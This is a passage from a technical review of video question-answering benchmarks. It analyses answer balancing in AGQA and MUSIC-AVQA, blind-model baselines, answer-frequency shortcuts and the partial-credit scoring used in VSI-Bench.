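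These labels needed repairs before a program could use them. If someone carries a blanket, they are also holding and touching it, but annotators often recorded only the carrying. The program would then answer "no" to "Were they touching the object they were carrying?" Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added such implied labels. They also merged synonyms and adjusted times, so that taking a pillow ends before holding it begins. The final labels cover 36 objects, 44 relationships and 157 actions.

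The generator has 28 programs, each with its own template, and 269 wordings. One template is "What did they [relationship] [time] [action]?", which can become "What did they carry before putting something on a table?" The program finds the action, searches the frames before it for the relationship "carry" and returns the object.

A few templates can produce millions of questions because a slot can hold a whole phrase. Suppose a video has ten labelled actions that follow one another. The question "Were they holding a dish?" can be limited to the time before, after or during any of them, which gives 30 more versions, or to the time between any two, which gives 45 more. "The object they were washing" can also replace "a dish", and "the shortest action" can replace the name of an action. The generator produced 192 million questions, or 20,000 per video, compared with about 200 per photograph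 for GQA. The 192 million questions have over 45 million different wordings but only 174 different answers.

Several rules exclude bad questions. For example, an action counts as the longest only if it lasts at least seven seconds longer than every other action, because the recorded start and end times are imprecise.

### Two rounds of balancing

The first round evened out the answers within broad types of reasoning, then within narrower groups such as "What were they holding first?" For questions with two possible answers, it made both equally frequent. For open questions, it used a version of GQA's smoothing, deleting questions with common answers until the most common 20% of answers accounted for at most 30% of the questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose this limit by trial, to get the smoothest distribution possible without deleting more than 90% of the questions.

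Before this round, the answer to "What were they lying on?" was "bed" 64% of the time, and afterwards it was 34%. Reaching 34% requires deleting at least 45 of every 100 of these questions, because even if all 36 with other answers are kept, only about 19 with the answer "bed" can remain.

This round also dealt with a shortcut that a blind test could not have detected, because the shortcut depends on the video. The question "What did they put down last before washing a dish?" often has the same answer as "What did they put down last?", so a model could ignore the time phrase and still be right. The program therefore deleted questions until the phrase changed the answer about as often as it didn't.

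The second round changed the mix of question structures so that open questions, which are harder to guess, made up half of the benchmark:

| Structure | Before balancing (millions) | After both rounds (millions) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 2.2 | 1.98 | 90% |
| Comparison of two actions or times | 1.5 | 0.57 | 38% |
| Choice between two named options | 6.1 | 0.59 | 10% |
| Yes/no about one statement | 131.0 | 0.59 | 0.5% |
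| Yes/no with "and" or "but not" | 52.0 | 0.19 | 0.4% |

Only 3.9 million questions remained, 2% of the original number. The number of open questions fell by just a tenth over both rounds, so the smoothing must have changed most of their answer distributions far less than it changed the one for "lying on".

### The same score without the video

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues trained three video networks on the balanced questions. They also trained one of them, HCRN, without the video:

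| Accuracy (%) | Most frequent answer | HCRN, blind | HCRN, sees video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
| Two possible answers | 50.0 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Open | 11.8 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Existence | 50.0 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Order of events | 49.2 | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| Naming an action | 4.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 |

Overall, the network scored 0.4 points higher with the video than without it. On questions about the order of events, it did slightly worse with the video. The best of the three networks, HME, reached 47.7%, so nobody could tell from these scores whether one network understood videos better than another. The result without video is most surprising on existence questions, because "yes" and "no" were equally common in every group that the program had balanced.

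### The dish and the refrigerator

*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) explains that the groups were too broad. The question "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" belonged to the group "holding a dish". Half the questions in that group had the answer "yes", but someone who opens a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, where people often hold dishes.

Suppose the group has 200 questions and only two time phrases:

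| | Yes | No | Best blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "before opening the refrigerator" | 60 | 20 | Yes, right 60 times |
| "before lying on a bed" | 40 | 80 | No, right 80 times |
| Whole group | 100 | 100 | Right 140 times |

The best blind score is 70%, although the group is perfectly balanced. AGQA 2.0 also uses the time phrase to define the group. In this example, it would keep 40 questions about the refrigerator and 80 about the bed, and the best blind score would fall to 50%.

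Questions such as "Were they running before or after watching television?" have no separate time phrase, but their answers were still predictable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that indirect references, such as "the object they were holding", were the cause, and used the functional programs to group questions by their references. HCRN's blind score on questions about order fell from 62.1% to 49.8%, but many more questions had to be discarded. For the template that asks which of two actions came first, the first version of AGQA kept 34% of the generated questions and AGQA 2.0 kept 5.5%.

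On existence questions, the blind score fell from 72.1% in AGQA to 50.1% in AGQA 2.0. The two sets of questions are not fully comparable, because AGQA 2.0 also dropped the largest existence template ("Did they [action]?") and reworded others. But balancing within finer groups was meant to bring the blind score down to chance, and no blind network scored above 51% across all questions with two possible answers.

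AGQA 2.0 also corrected mistakes in the programs. For "What was the person doing for the longest amount of time?", the earlier program had contained the answer, such as "sitting", so a model that received the program could have copied the answer from it. AGQA 2.0 has 96.85 million questions before balancing and 2.27 million after.

### Open questions still leak

For AGQA 2.0, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues trained all three networks with and without video:

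| Accuracy (%) | Two possible answers | Open | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 50.0 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| PSAC, blind | 49.0 | 31.6 | 40.3 |
| PSAC, sees video | 48.9 | 31.6 | 40.2 |
| HME, blind | 48.7 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| HME, sees video | 48.9 | 31.0 | 39.9 |
| HCRN, blind | 49.1 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| HCRN, sees video | 48.0 | 36.3 | 42.1 |

Blind networks answer about 31% of the open questions correctly, well above the 13% from giving the most frequent answer to every open question. That 13% is easy to beat because a blind model can give a different answer for each relationship. In the first version, "bed" was right for 34% of the questions about what someone was lying on, even after smoothing. If other relationships are similar, a model could reach roughly 31% by giving the most common answer for each relationship, without using the rest of the wording.

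Removing this advantage would require discarding many questions, because no answer could appear more often than the rarest one. If a group of 100 questions has ten different answers and the rarest occurs twice, only 20 questions would remain.

About half of the questions are open, so scoring at chance on the two-way questions and 31% on the open ones gives about 40% overall, which is a more useful baseline for AGQA 2.0 than 11%. HCRN beat this baseline by two points. Using the video raised its accuracy by five points on open questions and lowered it by one on the others. Some of that loss came from questions that offer two options, where it scored 47.4% without the video and 43.4% with it. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, but HCRN can score lower because it can also give an answer that the question did not offer.

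### Unseen combinations and longer questions

AGQA also tests recombination, in a way that resembles CLEVR's colour swap more than CFQ's splits because people picked the withheld combinations by hand. These include "before" with "standing up", "first" with "holding", and "carrying" with "paper". The parts appear separately in the training questions, but never together, and every test question contains one of the withheld combinations. In another test, networks are trained on questions that need few reasoning steps and evaluated on questions that need more. The cutoff differs between templates.

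The table gives the results for AGQA 2.0, all with video:

| Accuracy (%) | Unseen combinations, two-way | Unseen combinations, open | More steps, two-way | More steps, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 50.0 | 15.7 | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| PSAC | 46.5 | 19.3 | 47.7 | 14.8 |
| HME | 45.4 | 17.2 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
| HCRN | 44.9 | 20.1 | 47.0 | 23.7 |

The two-way results are weak evidence about recombination, because the same networks were already at chance on ordinary two-way questions. Overall scores on the test with more steps are also misleading, because HME's scores on the two kinds of question imply that about 99% of the questions in that test have just two possible answers. HME's higher overall score there, 47.7% against 39.9% on the standard test, is therefore not evidence that it does better on harder questions.

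The lowest scores are on open questions with an unseen pair of object and relationship. PSAC got 0.01% of them right, HME 0% and HCRN 2.9%, while one fixed answer would have been right 63% of the time. The way the split was made explains much of this. If "carrying" and "paper" never occur together in training, then "paper" is never the answer to "What were they carrying?" there, but it often is in the test. A network that had learned only the answer frequencies would score close to 0%, so these results are strong evidence that the networks relied on those frequencies, but weaker evidence that they could not recognise paper in someone's hands.

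### How many answers are correct

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked the first version by showing crowdworkers a video, a question and the recorded answer, and taking the majority vote of three people. The workers confirmed 86.0% of the answers overall, but only 70.7% for questions with "and" or "but not", which depend on two facts.

The workers also saw some deliberately wrong answers, and they rejected only 80% of these. If they accepted every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a confirmation rate of 86% would mean that about 82.5% of the answers are correct. But some rejected answers may have been right by the benchmark's definitions. For example, AGQA calls a towel a "blanket", and the workers had to learn this from notes beside the question.

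When workers chose the answer from a list instead, they picked the recorded one 71.6% of the time. For open questions, agreement fell from 83.5% to 57.9%. Choosing an answer takes more effort than confirming one, but people may also accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves.

As in GQA, many errors come from missing labels, for example when someone briefly touches a table while doing something else. Adding implied labels also causes some errors. When a video shows someone holding a dish but has no label for taking it, the program adds one just before the holding starts, even if the person walked into the frame already holding it.

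### Newer models

Newer models do clearly better on AGQA 2.0. The table combines the 2022 results for HCRN with later ones reported by Brilli and colleagues (SHG-VQA) and in *Video Understanding* (2026), a thesis on video models (MIST-CLIP and GSMT-CLIP):

| Accuracy (%) | All | Existence | Order of events | Object before or after an action | Object and relationship | Naming an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
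| HCRN, blind | 40.1 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 37.8 | 5.2 |
| HCRN | 42.1 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 40.3 | 5.5 |
| SHG-VQA | 49.2 | 56.1 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 46.4 | 10.1 |
| MIST-CLIP | 54.4 | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 51.7 | 19.7 |
| GSMT-CLIP | 56.2 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 53.9 | 21.2 |

The thesis gives no blind scores for its models, but the strict balancing partly makes up for this. Blind networks were at chance on questions about order, so most of GSMT-CLIP's 19-point lead over them probably comes from the video. Its 69% would have been much weaker evidence of this in the first version, where HCRN scored 62% blind on such questions. The 53.9% on objects and relationships is harder to interpret, because that category contains most of the open questions.

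Brilli and colleagues' model, GHR-VQA, takes automatically generated scene graphs as input instead of the video frames. On a random sample of 20,000 test questions, it scored 42.5% and HCRN scored 41.8%. GHR-VQA scored 56.3% on existence questions but 25.5% on questions about how long actions last, where HCRN scored 43.3%.

Large video-language models do not necessarily do well on AGQA without training on similar data. In *Enhancing Video-LLM Reasoning via Agent-of-Thoughts Distillation*, Shi, Di and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 AGQA questions and used GPT-3.5 to grade the answers. The model scored 27.4% before such training and 59.3% after training on about 159,000 questions, including 25,000 from AGQA. Adding written reasoning steps to the training raised the score to 60.9%. The best of the other base models reached 65.7%.

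Most of the 32-point gain may come from learning which answers AGQA uses. The same training raised accuracy by only 2 to 7 points on two general multiple-choice tests, and lowered it from 54.3% to 50.0% on ActivityNet-QA, another set of open-ended questions about videos. Testing a blind model with the same training would show how much of the gain depends on the video.

### Finer groups run out of questions

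AGQA 2.0 could always divide its groups further, for example by adding a second time phrase. But the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of questions. AGQA 2.0 generated about 14 million questions of the form "Were they [relationship] [object]?", with or without a time phrase. The table divides these evenly among all possible groups:

| Group defined by | Possible groups | Questions per group |
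|---|---|---|
| Relationship and object | 44 × 36 = 1,584 | 8,800 |
| Also before, after or while, and one action | 1,584 × 3 × 157 = 746,000 | 19 |
| Also "after" one action "but before" another | 1,584 × 157 × 156 = 38.8 million | 0.4 |

Many of these combinations never occur, so the actual groups are fewer and larger. But their number grows the same way, for the same reason that covering more slots together takes many more questions.

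Balancing deletes a larger share of the questions in small groups, even if the wording gives no clue to the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a group of 100 questions will rarely split exactly 50 to 50, and the program deletes the surplus. On average, it keeps 92% of the questions in groups of 100, 82% in groups of 20, 63% in groups of four and 50% in groups of two. A group with one question has only one answer, so AGQA deletes it. If the questions were divided so finely that each group had only one, AGQA would delete all of them.

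Generating more questions from the same videos can only partly balance the answers. If nearly everyone who opens a refrigerator in those videos was holding a dish beforehand, only new videos can supply the missing "no" answers to "Was the person holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?"

### Which patterns should balancing remove?

Researchers who study text have debated how far balancing should go. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the answer. For example, "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also understands "not amazing" and sarcasm. A model that classifies reviews by this word has learned how often reviewers use it in each way, which helps it sort reviews but doesn't show that it understands them.

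They also model how a data set comes to violate this standard. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the people collecting the data reject a share *r* of the negative examples that contain it. Then

P(positive | word) = 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If there are 50 positive and 50 negative examples and *r* is 0.2, rejection sampling removes ten negative examples, so 50 of the remaining 90 (56%) are positive. This creates an imbalance, whereas AGQA uses rejection sampling to remove one.

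Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 56% but makes the pattern easier to detect. The usual test statistic is

z = (observed share − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of examples with the word. At 56%, z is about 1.1 for 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and about 11 for 10,000, which could not. Gardner and colleagues found large numbers of such words in SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. They gave a trained model single words without any context and compared the 50 most skewed words for each answer with the 50 least skewed. On average, it assigned that answer a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the skewed words.

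According to their analysis, which assumes that words and edits are independent, editing examples can help only if the edits change the answer about half the time. In a set of yes/no questions, the edits changed the answer for a typical word 43% of the time, and nearly all the skew disappeared. They saw no improvement for film reviews where every edit reversed the answer.

Balancing single words does not remove all shortcuts, as Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show with four short reviews in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the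 pairs too would mean adding a negative "very good", a positive "very bad" and so on, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

They also doubt that researchers should look for it. People usually say only part of what they mean, so readers need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data without such patterns would not learn these defaults. Hudson and Manning made a similar argument for keeping the common answers in GQA common. Schwartz and Stanovsky would instead include more negation, sarcasm and metaphor in the data, let models decline to answer when unsure, and rely less on large training sets. They accept that balancing removes some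 harmful patterns.

This objection applies mainly to training data. A balanced test does not remove what a model has learned elsewhere, and it can show whether the model departs from its default answers when the evidence contradicts them. But AGQA's networks were also trained on balanced questions.

The argument that full balancing leaves nothing to learn also works differently for questions about videos. If "yes" and "no" were equally common for every question text, a blind model could do no better than chance, but a model with the video could still answer everything correctly. The argument applies again once the maker balances answers for combinations of text and video. The maker can reasonably balance the answers to "Were they holding a dish?" across videos that show a dish, which stops a model from answering "yes" whenever it sees one. But it would be absurd to balance them across videos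 in which someone is holding a dish, because the answer there should always be "yes".

The maker therefore has to decide which patterns are harmful. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a reply to Gardner and colleagues, that statistics alone can't settle this. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. "Pizza" would also stop predicting a positive review among reviewers with other tastes. Eisenstein shows that even in a very simple artificial grammar, foods, adjectives and negations must be exactly balanced for every word to be uninformative, and real text will almost never have that balance. A word can also be uninformative on its own and still affect the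 answer, as "not" does in the four short reviews.

The refrigerator phrase in AGQA combines both kinds of link. It specifies which part of the video to check, so changing it can rightly change the answer. It also hints that the video shows a kitchen, which would be useless in a collection filmed entirely in kitchens. Balancing answers within the phrase removes the hint but keeps the instruction, because a model still has to find when the refrigerator opens and check what the person was holding before then.

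## MUSIC-AVQA: a few templates about musical performances

AGQA 2.0 could delete almost 98% of its questions because its program had generated about 97 million. MUSIC-AVQA, a benchmark about videos of musical performances, has only about 45,600 questions, so deletion would leave too few. One group of researchers instead added videos with rare answers, and another reworded the test questions.

### 33 templates, 42 answers

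Li, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced MUSIC-AVQA in *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios*. It has 9,288 videos of 22 instruments. Most are one-minute clips from YouTube, and a fifth are synthetic. The questions are generated from 33 templates and are about the sound ("Is there a [instrument] sound?"), the picture ("Where is the performance?") or both ("Which [instrument] makes the sound first?").

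Annotators filled in these templates by hand. They watched a video and picked a template that nobody had yet used for it. Other annotators then chose the answer from a list of 42: "yes", "no", 22 instruments, 12 counts from 0 to "more than ten", and 6 locations. An answer became final once two annotators had chosen it. Because the answer is itself the label, MUSIC-AVQA has no functional program that could compute more questions from the same labels. Each video has about five questions, compared with 20,000 per video in AGQA before balancing.

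The answers in MUSIC-AVQA were not balanced. In *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, Liu, Dong and Zhang (2023) counted the answers for each template. They called a template biased if its most common answer made up more than 60% of the total when there were two possible answers, or more than 50% when there were more. By this standard, 15 of the 33 templates were biased. For "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?", 90% of the answers were "yes".

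The template for questions about which instrument plays first or last shows how such a skew affects scores. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it had about 880 questions, of which about 650 (74%) had the answer "simultaneously". A model that always gives this answer scores 74% without using the video or sound, which is higher than the 70% scored by a model that works out the order but makes a mistake in three of ten videos.

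### Scores without the sound or the picture

Li and colleagues trained versions of their own network, usually called AVST, on different inputs:

| Accuracy (%) | Sound questions | Picture questions | Questions about both | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 65.2 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| Question and sound | 67.8 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Question and picture | 68.8 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
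| Question, sound and picture | 70.7 | 69.7 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Full AVST | 74.1 | 74.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 |

Random guessing among the 42 answers would score 2.4%, so the question alone raises accuracy by more than 50 points. On questions about sound, the blind network reached 65.2%. Adding the sound raised this by less than three points, and adding the picture helped slightly more. Li and colleagues explain that two cellos are hard to tell apart by ear but easy to see. Another, simpler reason is that people in these videos usually play the instruments they are holding, so a model can answer "Is there a violin sound?" by looking for a violin.

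The shortcut also works in the other direction. Adding sound raised accuracy on questions about the picture by 18 points, since an audible instrument is usually on screen. High scores in all three template groups therefore don't show that a model has the three separate abilities the groups suggest.

### Adding videos with rare answers

Liu and colleagues' revised benchmark, MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, has 1,204 more videos and about 8,100 more question-answer pairs. The team found most of the new material through a targeted search. For example, they looked for ensembles and string quartets to get larger counts. They also flipped some videos horizontally, which turns the answer "left" into "right". To get "no" answers about whether the sound comes from the visible instrument, they made 794 videos by replacing the original music with that of a different instrument. Half the time the replacement came from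 the same family, such as another string instrument, which makes the mismatch harder to notice.

| Template or topic | Most common answer | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a voiceover?" | No | 79.6 | 48.3 | 456 |
| Which instrument plays first or last | Simultaneously | 74 | 41 | 713 |
| "Where is the performance?" | Indoor | 72.6 | 54.7 | 456 |
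| "Is there a [instrument] sound?" | Yes | 76.0 | 52.5 | 794 |
| "Are there [instrument] and [instrument] sounds?" | Yes | 78.8 | 61.5 | 423 |
| Whether one instrument plays longer | No | 68 | 53.9 | 182 |
| Kinds of instrument heard | 1 or 2 | 89 | 61 | 572 |
| Kinds of instrument seen | 1 or 2 | 91 | 80 | 204 |

Deleting questions until "simultaneously" made up 41% of the answers would have left about 390 of the 880 questions. Adding questions instead raised the total to about 1,590, but the template about two sounds is still above Liu and colleagues' own 60% limit.

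Some of the skew in the voiceover template came from wrong labels. Some annotators counted only human voices as voiceover, and others counted any sound from off screen. Liu and colleagues chose the second definition and corrected 169 of the 1,278 training questions they checked (13%). The corrections lowered the share of "no" answers to 68% before they added any videos.

Large counts are still rare, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. About 72% of the original YouTube clips are duets, and few recordings show many kinds of instrument. The figures in the last row imply that the original benchmark had about 1,350 questions with the answer 1 or 2, and about 130 with a larger answer. The 204 additions more than doubled the second group. Making the two groups equal would have taken another 1,000 or so videos with at least three kinds of instrument.

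To measure the effect on models, Liu and colleagues made a skewed and a balanced training set, each with 31,513 questions. They also made a balanced test of 10,819 questions and took a skewed sample of 9,119 from it. The other 1,700 questions are the ones that balance the test. Scores on these follow from the two totals:

| Model and training set | Skewed test (%) | Balanced test (%) | The other 1,700 questions (%) |
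|---|---|---|---|
| AVST, skewed | 73.1 | 69.4 | 50 |
| AVST, balanced | 72.0 | 71.2 | 67 |
| LAVISH, skewed | 74.6 | 70.4 | 48 |
| LAVISH, balanced | 74.0 | 73.4 | 70 |

LAVISH is a later network with a stronger image encoder. The totals differ by only a few points because most questions are the same in both tests. Balanced training raised scores on the questions with rarer answers by 17 to 22 points and lowered scores on the skewed test by about one point or less.

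Liu and colleagues also collected 1,643 pairs of yes/no questions. The questions in a pair have the same wording but are about different videos and have opposite answers. A model had to answer both correctly to get credit for the pair. A model given only the question scores 0% because it gives the same answer twice, and random guessing scores 25%. AVST scored 52.4%, LAVISH 54.5% and Liu and colleagues' own model 58.9%. All three therefore used the videos, but the test doesn't show whether they used the sound. If the question names an instrument that is neither visible nor audible, a model can correctly answer "no" from the images alone.

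### Rewording the test questions

In *Look, Listen, and Answer*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed only the test questions. They used a paraphrasing tool to reword each of the 9,129 questions 25 times and kept the 211,572 versions that at least two of three students approved. The resulting test set, MUSIC-AVQA-R, uses 465 different words, compared with 93 in the original.

| Accuracy (%) | Original wording | MUSIC-AVQA-R |
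|---|---|---|
| FCNLSTM, hears sound only | 60.3 | 54.1 |
| MCAN, sees picture only | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| AVST | 71.5 | 52.8 |
| LAVISH | 73.8 | 57.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' model | 72.2 | 67.0 |

AVST lost almost 19 points and scored below a network that receives no video. Ma and colleagues take such losses as a sign that the networks had memorised links between question words and answers. That is plausible, but AVST also learned its vocabulary from training questions that use only 93 different words. Most of the words in the new questions, such as "concurrently", were therefore unfamiliar to it, which could cause errors however well it processed the audio.

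Ma and colleagues' model lost only five points. They credit a training method that discourages the model from relying on the question, the sound or the picture alone. But the model still scored 64.8% when they removed the central part of this method. Its question encoder had already been trained on other text, which probably explains much of its lead over AVST.

Some of the rewordings also change the question. One original question asks which instrument sounds at the same time as the pipa, a Chinese lute. Of the 15 rewordings that Ma and colleagues print, six ask for a piece of music instead, although the recorded answer is still an instrument. One of the six is "The pipa is being played, but what musical composition is that?"

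MUSIC-AVQA-R also scores common and rare answers separately, using the same cutoff as GQA-OOD. On questions that require both sound and picture to count instruments, AVST scored 48.3% when the answer was common and 8.4% when it was rare. Ma and colleagues' model scored 70.1% and 39.8%. This gap doesn't depend on the rewording, since one could divide the original questions the same way.

The larger number of questions adds less precision than it seems to. If a model answers every version of a question the same way, its score rests on at most 9,129 independent answers. The standard error near 50% is then about 0.5 points, not the 0.1 points that 211,572 independent questions would give. Rewording also adds no new combinations of instruments, sounds and positions. If a violin is audible whenever it is visible in the original test, the same is true in the reworded one.

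### Do newer models listen?

Rewording the questions hardly affects models built on large language models. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (Dehdashti, 2026) adds a speech-recognition encoder to Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that doesn't accept audio, and trains the combination on 8,000 MUSIC-AVQA questions. The combined model scored 97.3% on the 7,402 test questions whose videos were still online. On samples from MUSIC-AVQA-R, it scored 96.5% for common answers and 95.6% for rare ones.

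When Dehdashti removed the music from the input, accuracy fell to 77.2%. It fell by more than 30 points on questions about the order of sounds, which instrument is louder or plays longer, and where a sound comes from. This is good evidence that the model used the music. But the drop may overstate how much the questions require it, since a model trained without music might have made better use of the picture.

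The 97.3% is harder to interpret. The official training and test questions share videos, so a model may be tested on recordings it was trained on. Without the music or the question, the model still scored 53.7%, which is surprisingly high when nothing in its input indicates whether the answer should be "yes", a number or the name of an instrument. Dehdashti suggests that it gave frequent answers, but information about the answers may also have leaked to it in some other way.

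A second experiment points to a much smaller role for sound. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) compared Qwen2-VL-7B with a model that also takes audio input, on all 9,129 test questions. The second model scored 15.1 points higher. It kept 92% of this lead when the soundtrack was silenced, so the sound added only about one point. It kept 69% when the soundtrack came from another video. Since the wrong music lowered the score more than silence did, the model was evidently processing the sound, but it could answer most of the questions without it.

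General models without extra training on the benchmark score much lower than Dehdashti's. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) reports 64.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which processes both visuals and sound. Li and colleagues' small network, trained on the benchmark's answers, scored 65.3% in 2022 from the question and picture alone. On another benchmark, AVQA, GPT-4o correctly answered about 76% of the questions from a single frame without sound, according to *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025).

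More direct tests use videos whose sound and picture conflict. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) muted one of several instruments in 39 videos and asked models whether it could be heard. Their question is almost identical to the MUSIC-AVQA template for which 76% of the original answers are "yes". The models were told that some instrument was muted. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 9.6% of the 73 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.5%. The correct answer was always "no", with no matching "yes" questions, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Still, the low scores show that the weaker models mostly relied on the picture or were simply biased towards "yes".

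For *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe videos of everyday scenes, half of which had the soundtrack of a different video. A judge model rated how well the descriptions matched the real sounds, giving scores of 60% for normal videos and 23% for mismatched ones. But when the researchers translated Qwen's internal representation of the sound into words, those words scored 61.4%. Qwen had recognised many sounds that it left out of its descriptions. Blocking the flow of visual information in the later layers improved its account of the sounds, which is strong evidence that the picture was overriding the sound.

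The 794 videos with replaced music in MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 create the same kind of conflict. A model can no longer rely on the visible instrument to tell which one is playing, so a separate score for these videos would measure listening better than the overall accuracy does.

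## VSI-Bench: a text-only model trained on the test questions

The answers in MUSIC-AVQA come from a list of 42, so anyone can count how often each one is correct. VSI-Bench is harder to check, because about half of its answers are numbers and close answers earn partial credit. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out from a video of a room what was in it, how large things were and where they stood. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, generated most of the questions from labelled 3D scans.

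### From 3D scans to questions

The 288 videos show real indoor places such as homes, offices, laboratories and factories. They come from three public collections of scans: ARKitScenes (150 scenes), ScanNet (88) and ScanNet++ (50). Each scan includes a cloud of measured points, and people have labelled the objects in it with boxes. Yang and colleagues converted the labels to one format, dropped rare categories and very small objects, and wrote templates for seven of the eight tasks. People devised the routes for the eighth task, route planning.

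| Task | What the question asks | Where the answer comes from | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many objects of one kind there are | Number of labelled objects | 565 |
| Object size | An object's longest dimension, in centimetres | Longest side of its box | 953 |
| Absolute distance | The gap between two objects, in metres | Closest pair of points sampled from the two boxes | 834 |
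| Room size | The floor area, in square metres | Outline of the scanned points | 288 |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to another | Distances between the objects | 710 |
| Relative direction | Where an object is for someone standing by a second and facing a third | Positions of the three objects | 968 |
| Appearance order | The order in which four kinds of object first appear | First frame in which enough of each is visible | 618 |
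| Route planning | Which turns lead from one object to another | Routes written by people | 194 |

The first four tasks have numerical answers and the others are multiple-choice.

Several rules exclude ambiguous cases. In questions about relative distance, the object to measure from must be the only one of its kind. The program also drops the question if any two of the four distances are within 15 cm of each other, or 30 cm in rooms larger than 40 square metres. In one version of the direction task, an object counts as "back" if the person would have to turn at least 135 degrees to face it. A difference of two degrees could therefore change the answer from "right" to "back", so the program leaves out objects close to such a boundary. It also leaves out objects too near to or too far from each other for the direction to be clear. It drops questions about order of appearance if two objects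 appear at almost the same time.

Reviewers then answered the questions without seeing the recorded answers and flagged those that seemed wrong. Yang and colleagues traced each error to its source and corrected the label, template or rule, which also fixed other questions with the same fault. Many errors remained, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a later benchmark that rebuilt most of these tasks with new labels.

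The generator limits the number of questions per scene and spreads the correct answers evenly over the option letters, so a model gains nothing by always choosing A. But it may still gain by choosing "lamp" whenever a lamp is among the options, because balancing the letters doesn't ensure that each object is the correct answer equally often.

### Partial credit and the answer "2"

VSI-Bench scores numerical answers by mean relative accuracy:

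MRA = (1 ÷ 10) × Σ<sub>θ</sub> [ |guess − truth| ÷ truth < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, ..., 0.95

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ten values of θ set limits on the relative error, from 50% down to 5%. The score is the share of these limits that the guess meets.

Suppose there are three chairs and a model answers "2". The relative error is 1/3, or 33.3%. This is below the limits of 50%, 45%, 40% and 35% but above the other six, so the answer scores 0.4. If there are four chairs, the error is exactly 50%. An error must be below a limit to count, not equal to it, so "2" scores 0.

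The formula favours low guesses because it divides the error by the true value. Answering "2" when the truth is 3 earns 0.4, but answering "3" when the truth is 2 earns nothing, because the error is 50%. A guess can earn credit only if the true value is less than twice the guess and more than two thirds of it.

In VSI-Bench, 53% of the answers to counting questions are "2", and a model that gives this answer every time scores 62%, according to *ReVSI*. The nine points above 53 must be partial credit for questions whose answer is 3. At 0.4 points each, this implies that about 22% of the answers are 3:

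0.53 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.4 ≈ 0.62

Always answering "3" would earn at most about 35%, even if every remaining answer were 4.

One of the generator's rules contributes to this shortcut. To avoid trivial questions, Yang and colleagues excluded kinds of object that occur only once in a scene. The smallest possible answer is therefore 2, and most rooms have few objects of any one kind.

A fixed answer still beats some strong models. In *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before answering, scored 60.8% on counting with 64 frames of video. A model that counts from the video but makes some mistakes can score below one that never uses the video, so a counting score near 60% doesn't show whether a model can count.

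### Why the blind scores looked reassuring

Yang and colleagues tested their models without video and found that most did worse than always giving the most frequent answer for each task, which scores 34.0% overall. GPT-4o scored 34.0% with the video and 14.5% without it. *Cambrian-S* (2025) reports a similar result for another model, which scored 25.8% with 32 frames and 17.4% with none. Yang and colleagues took the results without video as evidence that the video is essential.

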